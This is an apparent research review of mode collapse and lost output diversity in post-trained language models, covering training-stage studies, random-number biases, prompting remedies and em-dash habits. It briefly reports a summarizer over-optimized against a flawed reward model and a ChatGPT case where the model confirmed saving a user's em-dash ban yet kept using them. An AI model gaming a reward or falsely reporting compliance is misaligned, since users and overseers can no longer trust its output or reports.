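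Even when both stages contribute to a habit, we can ask which one would have to change for it to disappear. If A was already much more likely than the alternatives in the starting model, it would remain so even if raters had no preference, but if A was rare, the habit depends on the reward.

On this account, the sharpening hypothesis is right about answers of equal merit. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so the base model's most likely answer remains the most likely. But in janus's tests, text-davinci-002's ranking of numbers looked unrelated to the base model's, except that both gave 42 a high probability. Typicality bias alone can't move 97 from the middle of the list to the top. Later training must have either favoured 97 or disturbed the numbers' probabilities by accident. The formula describes RLHF and applies only loosely to a model trained with FeedME, but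 plain sharpening would preserve the order under any training method.

Raising the temperature gave another sign that more than sharpening was going on. It flattens a model's token probabilities, so it should undo simple sharpening. But when janus raised it to 1.4, the replies about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense. This test is less conclusive than the one with numbers because, as Slocum and colleagues explain, the power in the formula applies to whole answers, and changing the temperature token by token doesn't reverse it. For a one-token answer, such as 97, the two operations are the same.

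When preferences are strong, finding an answer occasionally in the base model's output does little to support the sharpening hypothesis. At β = 0.1, a preference of 80 to 20 multiplies the odds by about a million, so an answer that the starting model would give once in a million tries could end up with half the probability.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes a perfectly trained model, and Kirk and colleagues have direct evidence that theirs wasn't one. A larger β should hold the model closer to the SFT model and so preserve more variety, but when they tried several values, a larger β gave less variety among summaries of the same post, and generally worse summaries. They offer no explanation. We therefore can't count on a larger KL penalty alone to cure mode collapse in a real model. The percentages above show a tendency of the objective, but they don't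 predict how any particular model will behave.

A reward model can also be wrong. OpenAI once deliberately over-optimized a summarizer against a reward model fitted to human judgements, and the summarizer wrote nearly every summary in one odd template that no rater wanted, with misspellings such as "postponees". The formula still describes the result that such training approaches, but the favoured output reflects the reward model's mistake and is little evidence of what people prefer.

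Even with a correct reward, a model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rewards that are 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one, as in RLVR. With a very small β, the ideal model gives only valid answers and keeps them in their original proportions, so there is no mode collapse. In a real network, greater validity may come with less variety. Suppose one version is 95% valid with a KL divergence of 1, and another repeats a few safe answers, is 99% valid and has a divergence of 5. The second has 0.04 more reward and a penalty that is 4β larger, so it scores higher whenever β is below 0.01. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

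Collapse can also occur on the way to the optimum, with no human preferences involved. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training that simply maximizes the average reward. In their simplified model, the odds of answer i over answer j change at the rate

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is the answer's advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and the remaining 50% goes to a wrong one. With rewards of 1 and 0, both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The first gets an update of 0.15 and the second only 0.10, so the more common answer pulls ahead although it is no better.

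Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable under this objective is too strong for answers with exactly equal rewards. If every answer had the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the model would not change. If there is also a wrong answer, the drift slows as the model stops giving it. A KL penalty also pulls equally rewarded answers back towards their original proportions. Still, collapse occurred in an experiment on a grid with four equally good regions, where a standard reinforcement learning method settled on one region even with a bonus for exploring. When the researchers divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred, the trained program visited all four.

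This last mechanism favours whichever answer is slightly ahead when reinforcement learning begins. That lead could come from pretraining, from SFT or from chance in the early samples.

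## Diversity lost at each training stage of Olmo 3

Kirk and colleagues' results leave open how much variety supervised fine-tuning removes. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used checkpoints from every training stage of Olmo 3 to measure how varied the model's answers were at each one.

### Three training lines and sixteen answers

The study covers 13 models with 7 billion parameters each, consisting of one base model and its descendants in three training lines.

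The Think line produces a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The model is trained with SFT on about 2.3 million examples generated by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then with DPO, and finally with RLVR.

The Instruct line produces an assistant that answers directly. It has the same three stages but uses different data. Its 2.2 million SFT examples leave out written reasoning and come from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Its SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model.

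The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general set of tasks.

Karouzos and colleagues gave every model 15 tasks: three in summarizing, three in programming, four in mathematics and factual questions, two in following instructions, one in story writing, and two with open-ended or contested questions. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6, then removed any written reasoning and analyzed only the final answers.

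To compare meanings, they used the same kind of score as Kirk and colleagues, based on vectors that a separate network computes from the answers. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, and the diversity score is

D = 1 − (average cosine over the 120 pairs)

A score of 0 means all the answers have the same meaning by the network's measure, and a score near 1 means they are unrelated. Averaged over the 15 tasks, the base model scored 0.32, the final Think model 0.12 and the final Instruct model 0.11. This table shows the loss at each training stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

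| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's SFT made the answers more varied, despite the −38. That number compares the model after SFT with the base model, but this SFT started from a Think model that had only 38% of the base model's diversity left. SFT raised this to 62%.

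### The same method with different data

SFT therefore removed most of the variety in one model line and restored some of it in the other, so the method alone can't explain the difference. The effect of DPO also depended on the training before it. On one set of news summaries, the Instruct model's diversity score fell from 0.282 to 0.083 during DPO, while the Think model's score was already low at 0.090 and fell to 0.064.

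Karouzos and colleagues think the Think line lost so much diversity at SFT because only two models wrote its examples. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the number of teacher models separately. The two SFT datasets also differ in format and subject matter, and the two runs started from different models. A direct test would train the base model several times on the same prompts, with answers from one, two or ten teachers. Until then, the evidence better supports the paper's more cautious wording, that the losses "co-vary" with the data, than its conclusion that the data determine them.

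The two lines have similar final scores, so the paper infers that the data affect when a model loses variety more than how much it loses overall. Two lines are very few for such a conclusion, and both come from a model that had already lost 62% of its variety.

The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because this training hardly changed the models' performance on most of the tasks, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the base model got 56% right and the RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think. A judge model preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning did improve accuracy, raising the GSM8K score from 77% to 80%, but it also removed 37% of the base model's diversity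 on that task.

### Why fine-tuning can narrow or widen

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, explain how SFT can either increase or decrease the variety of a model's answers. SFT trains the model to match a target distribution of answers, so the model's variety should move toward that of the target.

They measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If answer y has probability p(y), this collision probability is

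C(p) = Σ p(y)²

Collision probability is the chance that two independently drawn answers match. It is 0.5 for two answers split 50:50 and 0.82 for a 90:10 split. The ratio R divides the model's collision probability by the target's, so a model that answers 90:10 where people are split 50:50 has R = 1.64. If R is above 1, the model's answers vary too little, and if it is below 1, they vary too much.

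Skobelev and colleagues prove that, with p for the target and q for the model,

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

Training can lower the SFT loss only by reducing KL(p‖q), because the rest of the loss comes from the unpredictability of the target itself. A model that has learned its target well is therefore about as varied as the target.

A model trained on too little data can be too uniform or too varied. Suppose the true split between two answers is 50:50, and two training runs end at 70:30 and 30:70. The runs average to the true split, but each has a collision probability (the chance that two samples match) of 0.58 instead of 0.50, so random error makes models too uniform. If the true split is 90:10 and the model has only reached 70:30, it is too varied, with a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.82.

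The experiments fit this account. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this fine-tuning, three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to 1, but fine-tuning on a small amount of data raised its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. On programming problems, two models started more varied than human programmers and two less varied, and fine-tuning brought all four closer to the human level.

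If this applies to Olmo 3, the Think model may have lost variety by accurately learning its teachers' answers. Those teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had already been through post-training by their own developers, so some of the narrowing could have happened there. Sampling 16 answers per prompt from each teacher would test this. If the teachers' diversity scores were as low as the Think model's after SFT, the model would have copied their lack of variety.

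### Wording, meaning and mistakes

The summaries in Kirk and colleagues' study lost variety in both wording and meaning. In Olmo 3, wording often became more varied while meaning narrowed. On story prompts, the final Think model told similar stories in different words. Over the Think line's training, the length-adjusted score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

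Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapses in meaning but not in wording. This is too general, because the wording score also fell on GSM8K, from 0.45 to 0.32. The score also drops when an answer repeats itself, as answers from base models often do at low temperatures, so some of the rise on stories may only mean that the trained model stopped repeating itself.

The meaning score has a different weakness. Two essays on opposite sides of a question can get similar vectors because they discuss the same things. On a set of contested questions, the final Think model lost 78% of the base model's diversity, but a classifier trained to detect contradictions found slightly more contradiction than agreement among Think's answers. It found more agreement than contradiction among the Instruct model's answers. Karouzos and colleagues can't say whether the contradictions in Think's answers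 reflect different viewpoints or inconsistency.

Part of the lost variety was wrong answers, whose removal is desirable. To separate this from narrowing among correct answers, the researchers calculated the diversity score twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 answers and once for only the correct ones. They report that narrowing among correct answers made up 83% of the loss on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions about form, and 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks. For two sets of programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval, they report 38% and less than 10%.

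The paper's 38% figure for MBPP doesn't match its own scores. Between the base model and the final Instruct model, diversity fell by 0.222 among all answers and by 0.138 among correct ones, so the drop among correct answers is about 62% of the overall drop. The 38% may be the share that came from removing mistakes. The 62% is approximate because the score for correct answers leaves out prompts with fewer than two correct answers, which for the base model probably excludes many of the harder problems.

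Losing variety among correct answers can still matter, because varied attempts are useful when a model is unreliable. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score from 56% to 80%. It raised Think's score by less than half a percentage point, although Think had little room to improve.

Mistakes are harder to separate from real variety on open-ended tasks. A base model that misreads a request or goes off topic gets a high diversity score. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a newer stage-by-stage study of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, puts three demonstrations before each question to get steadier answers from base models. The models can copy the demonstrations' formatting, so the study uses one version with lists and emphasis and another with the formatting removed.

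### Asking for variety

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by anything a user does with the finished model. They base this on an experiment that switched off the Think models' written reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. They report that this restored no diversity on any task, but their diversity scores for the final Think model's summaries clearly rose.

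| Texts summarized | Diversity with reasoning | Without reasoning | Base model | Preferred to reference, with reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.161 | 0.323 | 0.353 | 38% | 13% |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.091 | 0.220 | 0.279 | 98% | 50% |
| News (XSum) | 0.092 | 0.167 | 0.451 | 96% | 74% |

With reasoning switched off, diversity on the Reddit posts returned almost to the base model's level. The last two columns show how often a judge model preferred the summary to a reference summary, and they suggest that much of the new variety consisted of worse summaries. On the other 12 tasks, diversity rose by less than 0.05 or fell. Switching off reasoning is therefore a poor remedy, as the paper argues, but the study didn't test prompts that ask for variety.

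Such prompts work on other models, depending on how they are phrased. *NoveltyBench* (2025) reports that a system prompt asking for unique answers made little difference, while asking for a different answer with the earlier ones still in context worked well. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, also got more variety at similar quality by having a model write several candidates in one reply or one after another, which likewise keeps earlier answers in context so the model can avoid repeating them.

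*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by taking the choice away from the model. The model first lists the decisions that will shape its answer, such as the setting of a story, and several options for each. Ordinary software then picks one option per decision at random, and the model writes an answer that fits all the choices. With 256 responses per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8, this gave 7.1 times the diversity of ordinary sampling on open-ended chat, excluding responses clearly below the model's usual quality.

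When Claude picked from its own lists instead of having an option chosen at random, it favoured options near the middle, and diversity fell by about half. Claude could still name many alternatives, so low variety in a model's usual answers doesn't mean that post-training erased the others. Among Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes, the method also worked better in those that followed instructions better, even where ordinary sampling became less varied. Post-training can therefore narrow a model's default answers while improving its ability to follow a prompt that widens them.

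Geng and colleagues did not test Olmo 3, whose 7-billion-parameter models are much weaker than Claude Opus 4.8, so the size of the gain on Olmo 3 is unknown. Prompting may not recover all the lost diversity. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), restoring the pretrained weights in some layers of a post-trained model increased diversity even when the prompt already used Zhang and colleagues' method of asking for several answers with their probabilities.

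### Reinforcement learning on known pretraining data

In Olmo 3, it is hard to trace a style of answer to the pretraining documents it came from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by pretraining small models from scratch on mathematical text and three collections of solved problems, each with a recognizable format. Every TinyGSM solution is a Python function called `simple_math_problem()`, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions use ordinary prose. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format.

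A model with 150 million parameters that had learned all three formats switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's within one pass through the training problems. Its accuracy rose most during the same period. Other mixtures also ended with one dominant format, but not always the one most common at the start. Before reinforcement learning, one model gave 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's became dominant.

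Accuracy explains many, but not all, of these outcomes, since the most accurate format usually became dominant. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began with similar shares of the two formats, and TinyGSM's was again more accurate. OpenMathInstruct1's format became dominant anyway, and the model ended up less accurate than the earlier one. A larger, 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three collections switched to prose, although prose was its least common format at first and TinyGSM's was more accurate.

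When reinforcement learning used a β of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the 150-million-parameter model still gave some prose answers and was about as accurate. Repeatedly fine-tuning the original model on its own correct answers shifted it only mildly towards one format.

During reinforcement learning, a model pretrained only on TinyGSM developed a punctuation habit similar to those of chatbots. It at first used both single and double quotation marks around the text that describes each function, then settled on one kind. Python accepts both, so the reward did not directly favor either. The habit may have spread because it happened to accompany correct answers, or because one form was slightly more common at the start.

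These results partly support the sharpening hypothesis, because reinforcement learning amplified formats the models already had. But it sometimes amplified a less common format over a more common one, so a habit's frequency in the base model doesn't predict whether it will become the default. The experiment also couldn't show whether post-training can create a new format, since the models had seen all the tracked formats in pretraining and earning the reward didn't require a new one.

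Both pretraining and post-training shaped how these models answer. Pretraining supplied the formats and reinforcement learning made one of them dominant, and changing either stage could change the result. The two stages are also hard to separate because other post-trained models wrote part of the pretraining text. GPT-3.5 wrote TinyGSM's solutions, and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct wrote OpenMathInstruct2's. Olmo 3's Think line similarly learned from other models' output during SFT.

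## Random numbers that are not random

When a user asks for a random whole number from 1 to 100, each number should come up 1% of the time. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for such a number in 200 separate calls, and it answered 42 in 78% of them. When they added "Do not pick 42", it never picked 42, but it chose 37 in 52% of its answers.

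So the model never gave the banned answer but still failed the task. The same thing happened with numbers from 1 to 10. The model answered 7 in 97% of calls, and when 7 was banned, it answered 3 in 71%. Its automatic response seems to be to settle on one number, whichever it is, and banning the favourite doesn't prevent that. Bans worked better for letters, where G made up 47% of the answers before the ban and its replacement, K, made up only about 16% after it.

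### Measuring the error

The total variation (TV) distance measures how far a model's answers Q are from a target distribution P:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

If the prompt asks for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the model always answers A, each proportion is off by 0.3. The distance is therefore 0.3, which is also the share of answers that would have to change. A distance of 0 means the proportions are exactly right.

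In their main experiments, Jang, Kim and Lee stated one of five target distributions in each prompt: an even spread over the numbers 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70:30 split, and two uneven splits among five options. A model that always gave the most likely answer would have an average error of 0.54 on these targets. A perfect random source would still have an error of about 0.03 for a coin and 0.06 for five equal options, because 200 draws rarely match the target proportions exactly.

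GPT-4o's average error was 0.52, close to complete collapse. It responded to the stated proportions, but by always picking the option with the larger share. When the researchers changed the split from 70:30 to 30:70, it switched from always answering A to always answering B. With no stated split, it favoured A over B by about 665 to 1. Telling it to answer A 70% of the time raised that ratio to about 2.5 million to 1.

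Raising the temperature to OpenAI's limit of 2 can't fix odds like these. Temperature T divides the log-odds by T, and the log-odds here are 14.75. A 70:30 split has log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so reaching it would take a temperature of about 17.

### The error at each training stage

Tuned models did worse than their base models in all three families that Jang, Kim and Lee compared. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5-7B, which collapsed completely. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so preference training isn't necessary for the effect.

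All three base models had errors of 0.30 or more on both uneven five-way targets. Tuning improved one result, cutting Llama's error on the 70:30 split from 0.15 to 0.02.

In OLMo 2, the error grew at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Each stage builds on the one before, so DPO or RLVR alone might not have this effect. But Qwen2.5-Coder, which had further pretraining on code, had an error of 0.168, slightly lower than that of the base model it started from.

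One weakness of the comparison is that the base models saw three solved examples before each question, while the tuned models got a plain chat request. To remove this difference, the researchers used the same prompt throughout and changed only the parameters θ:

θ = θ_base + α(θ_tuned − θ_base)

An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 exaggerates the tuning. In Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.198 at α = 0 to 0.291 at 0.5, 0.459 at 1 and 0.519 at 1.25. In OLMo 2, it rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.317 in the SFT model and 0.410 at α = 1.25. This is the best evidence that the tuning itself causes much of the concentration.

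### Where the favourite numbers come from

These experiments don't explain why the number is 42. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that 42 is common in the training data, which is plausible because Douglas Adams made it famous as the answer to life, the universe and everything. If so, 42 comes from human text, even though post-training makes it the dominant answer.

Language models' preference for 7 fits this account well. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked for whole numbers from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each of several Llama 3.1 models. The base models' most common answer was 7, by a small margin. All four tuned versions chose 7 more often than the base models did, and Meta's own tuned version chose it most of the time. People also tend to choose 7 when asked for a random digit.

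Over larger ranges the account breaks down. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability of every answer directly, which avoids the errors of sampling. For each number n, the calculation is

P(n) = P(writing n) × P(stopping after n)

Without the second factor, the probability of answering 1 would include answers such as 17, which also begin with 1. Ansari compared 15 small tuned models with their base models on picking random numbers from 1 to 30. Each tuned model's answers were less evenly distributed than its base model's.

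The base version of Google's gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of 3.1%, slightly less than it would get if every number were equally likely. The tuned version gave it 99.96%. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, at 17.8%, but the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 99.3% and almost never answered 17. As with text-davinci-002 and the number 97, sharpening alone can't explain these changes. Ansari had the correct base model for each tuned model and exact probabilities, though the prompts differed somewhat because the base models needed examples.

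Tuned models did avoid some of the same numbers. For numbers up to 100, the typical base model gave multiples of 10 about 92% as often as uniform random choice would, while the typical tuned model almost never gave them. The tuned models also nearly always avoided the first and last numbers in the range. Base models gave those about a third to a half as often as the numbers between, but their prompt may have encouraged this, because neither of its two example answers was at an end of its range.

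Avoiding round numbers might also help explain why tuned models favour 42. In the range up to 100, the most common favourite among base models was 50, with 42 close behind, while the most common among tuned models was 42. If tuning teaches a model that 50 doesn't look random, 42 is an obvious replacement.

Ansari suspects that post-training data reflect people's habits of choosing numbers, but says this can't be tested because none of the models' post-training data are public. But the data for one of the models, OLMo 2, are public, and searching them for requests for random numbers would be an easy first test.

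### Lists, games and poems

When West and Potts asked models for ten numbers from 0 to 10 in one reply, the overall frequencies were much more even than when the models gave one number per reply. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four tuned models were more even than the base model. But the tuned models most often produced a list with no repeats, which would happen by chance only about once in 650 lists. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a truly random source would.

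An opponent can exploit predictable moves in games such as rock-paper-scissors. West and Potts had the models play against a program that had access to the probabilities of their next moves and countered the most likely one. A perfectly random player would break even. The 70-billion-parameter base model was the least predictable, but its loss rate was still 15 percentage points higher than its win rate. The gap was 21 points for the Tülu version with SFT only, 34 for the full Tülu 3 version and 50 for Meta's tuned version.

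A small poetry contest suggests why developers might accept this trade. Human judges chose a base model's poem as the most original on all four topics, but never as the most pleasant. Their general preferences matched their ratings of pleasantness more closely than those of originality, and RLHF and DPO train on preferences.

### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models still give some numbers far more often than others. Over 200 calls, Jang, Kim and Lee got 47 every time from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 42 in 91% of answers from Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 did much better. Its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of the total, and it gave 59 different numbers, while a random source would give about 87. Its average error on the five stated targets was 0.29, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o.

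On a broader test, the order was reversed. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) sets 448 problems, most of which ask for one draw from a statistical distribution or one possible output of a program that uses random numbers. It compares 100 answers per problem with the true distribution by measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The standard is lenient, since a model fails only if that gap exceeds about 0.22. Even so, GPT-4o passed 23.9% of the problems, GPT-5.4 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4.7%. The best score was 32.6%, from Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super. Many of the problems require a model to work out the distribution first, so a failure doesn't always mean collapse. Reasoning raised the pass rate by at most 3.5 percentage points in the four models tested with it.

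Abaskohi and colleagues also report that instruction tuning slightly improved three small models, which would contradict the results above, but the signs in their table's column of changes seem to be reversed. Their results by category imply that tuning lowered the share of the same problems passed from 11.3% to about 6.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, and from 16.6% to about 13.3% for Qwen3.5-2B. Only Ministral 3B did slightly better after tuning.

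Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### Ten ways to ask

Jang, Kim and Lee tried ten prompts on GPT-4o with the five stated targets. The first eight ask for one answer per call, and the last two ask for a whole distribution.

| What the prompt does | Average error |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.52 |
| Reports the model's own measured bias back to it | 0.47 |
| Apologises for unclear instructions and restates the target | 0.48 |
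| Describes the bias as that of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Names mode collapse and asks the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Gives 20 demonstrations in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Asks the model to work silently through four steps | 0.43 |
| Gives an algorithm for drawing a random answer | 0.48 |
| Asks for a list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| Asks for the probabilities, and software draws from them | 0.03 |

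Naming the bias changed the answers, though not usefully. It reduced the error on the 70:30 split to 0.125, but on the two uneven five-way targets the error was larger than if the model had always given the most likely option. The model probably began to favour a different option, much as it did when told not to pick 42.

One demonstration helped on Memo Trap, but 20 failed here, where there is no correct word to copy. After 20 examples in a 70:30 ratio, A is still the most likely next answer, so a model that always gives the most likely answer will always answer A.

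The algorithm failed for a more basic reason. The model had to think of a random number u between 0 and 1, then answer A if u was below 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o followed the rule every time, but its values of u ran only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it always answered A. On two of the five-way targets, most of its answers didn't match the u it had written.

### Overriding the habit or changing the task

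The last two prompts work very well, but the model was writing out the requested proportions rather than sampling at random. The 20 answers came in nearly the same order in every list, and for the coin the model tended to alternate heads and tails. On the even spread from 1 to 5, the error was 0.000, lower than a real random source would normally produce. When the researchers asked for a "list" of one answer, the error returned to between 0.30 and 0.60.

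Asking for probabilities goes even further, because software then does all the random sampling. This bypasses GPT-4o's habit of settling on one answer, but the habit was still there whenever the task called for one answer. Similarly, replacing the printed word with a patch of colour makes the Stroop task easy because people can name the colour without overriding an urge to read.

Copying proportions from the prompt is also weak evidence of what a model has learned. A better test used 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with no percentages in the prompt. Some researchers now simulate such surveys by having a model play many different people and answer as each one. When GPT-4o answered as 100 people with varied backgrounds, its totals differed from the real ones by 0.46 on average, compared with 0.22 when it estimated the percentages directly. The model evidently had information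 about the spread of opinion that its separate answers didn't reflect.

A method that keeps one answer per call helped less. Jang, Kim and Lee randomly varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description, which reduced the survey error from 0.46 to 0.36. This randomness also came from outside the model.

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models simulate biased coins. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for a 0 or a 1, 100 times at each of 101 probabilities, and added up the errors. The total error for direct requests was 19.8 on average, while a perfect source would score about 3 by chance. The total was 25.4 when the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, and as low as 12.5 when it stated the probabilities of both outcomes. Written reasoning didn't help consistently across models.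 Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was nevertheless good at judging whether a set of 100 flips had come from a given coin.

Their solution adapts rejection sampling, a standard statistical method. Software first flips a fair coin and shows the model the result. The model then decides whether to accept it, given the target probability p of a 1. The ideal chance of accepting a result x is

A(x) = P(x) / (M × 0.5)

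where P(x) is the target probability of x and M is twice the larger of p and 1 − p. If p is 0.7, the model should accept every 1 and about 43% of the 0s. Rejected flips are thrown away, and 70% of those that remain are 1s. This reduced the total error from 19.8 to 6.1. The model still has to make an unpredictable choice about the 0s, so the method doesn't replace its task entirely, but the outside coin does much of the work.

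Strong models can also use a programming tool or work through a random-number algorithm step by step. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* points out that such an algorithm needs a starting value, or seed. If the model has to choose the seed itself, that choice has the same problem as any other number the model tries to pick at random.

### Verbalized sampling

Jokes and stories don't require exact proportions, and changing the task is often fine. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute mode collapse largely to typicality bias, developed a prompt for such tasks called verbalized sampling. The user asks for several responses in one reply, say five, each with its probability. The user then keeps the whole set or has software choose one, either with equal chances or according to the stated probabilities. To get more unusual responses, the user can ask for ones with a probability below 0.10.

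The idea is that each kind of request has its own most typical reply. For "tell me a joke about coffee", that is one familiar joke, while for a request for five jokes it is a list of different ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking the model for probabilities as well brings the replies closer to the spread it learned in pretraining. As a check, they had Claude Sonnet 4 list US states with probabilities, and these closely matched how often each state appears in a public collection of web text. The check is indirect because Claude's own training data may differ.

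In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. People also rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct request | Plain list of five | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, the probabilities seem to have mattered more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from the probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% with a plain list and 87.2% with probabilities, while Llama 8B covered 92.4% and 93.8%. Lists can also reduce quality, though Zhang and colleagues found a smaller drop in larger models.

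They also tested verbalized sampling on poems after each training stage of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With direct requests, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30% throughout. DPO therefore further narrowed what the model wrote by default, but not the range it could produce when asked for several poems at once. Some of the diversity lost during SFT was still missing with verbalized sampling.

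## Em dashes that persist after users forbid them

GPT-4o never answered 42 once the prompt said "Do not pick 42", but many ChatGPT users had less success forbidding em dashes. In *ChatGPT's failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person describes forbidding them several times in the same conversation. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed that it had saved the preference but kept using them. Another user selected a sentence with an em dash and asked ChatGPT to remove or replace the dash, but the new version also contained one.

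In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when users forbid em dashes in their custom instructions, which apply to all of their conversations. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* notes that ChatGPT used to ignore this request.

The announcement followed the release of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI promoted as better at following instructions. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI had not made ChatGPT use fewer em dashes by default, and that some users replied to Altman with examples of the instruction still failing. OpenAI was more cautious in its own post than Altman was in his. According to heise's *Sam Altman*, the company said only that ChatGPT was now better at avoiding em dashes when custom instructions forbid them. Neither statement covers a ban given mid-chat, which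 the forum users had tried.

### Twelve models and three instructions

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured how often twelve models from five companies used em dashes. Each model wrote 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, first without restrictions and then with an instruction to write flowing prose and avoid markdown (symbols that format plain text, such as asterisks for bold type and hyphens for list items). The instruction removed almost all markdown from every model's essays, but its effect on em dashes varied. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words to 9.10, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 3.53 to zero. Two Llama models used no em dashes with or without the instruction.

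In a separate run with four of the models, Freeburg added a third condition that forbade both markdown and em dashes. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown forbidden | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Em dashes also forbidden | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

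The explicit ban cut GPT-4.1's em dashes by two thirds, to 3.86 per 1,000 words, but a user who forbids em dashes wants none. If they occur independently, the chance that a text of n words has none is exp(−0.00386n), which is about 46% for a 200-word email and 2% for a 1,000-word essay. Many users would therefore conclude that the model had ignored the ban.

The ban was less effective in longer texts. When Freeburg asked for 5,000-word essays, forbidding em dashes roughly halved GPT-4.1's rate, from 14.03 per 1,000 words to 6.97. Freeburg suggests that longer texts need more transitions, but that would raise the total number of em dashes, not necessarily the rate. The instruction may lose influence as the text gets longer, or the first few em dashes may make later ones more likely, because models tend to continue patterns already in the text. With only three topics, the difference could also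 be partly chance.

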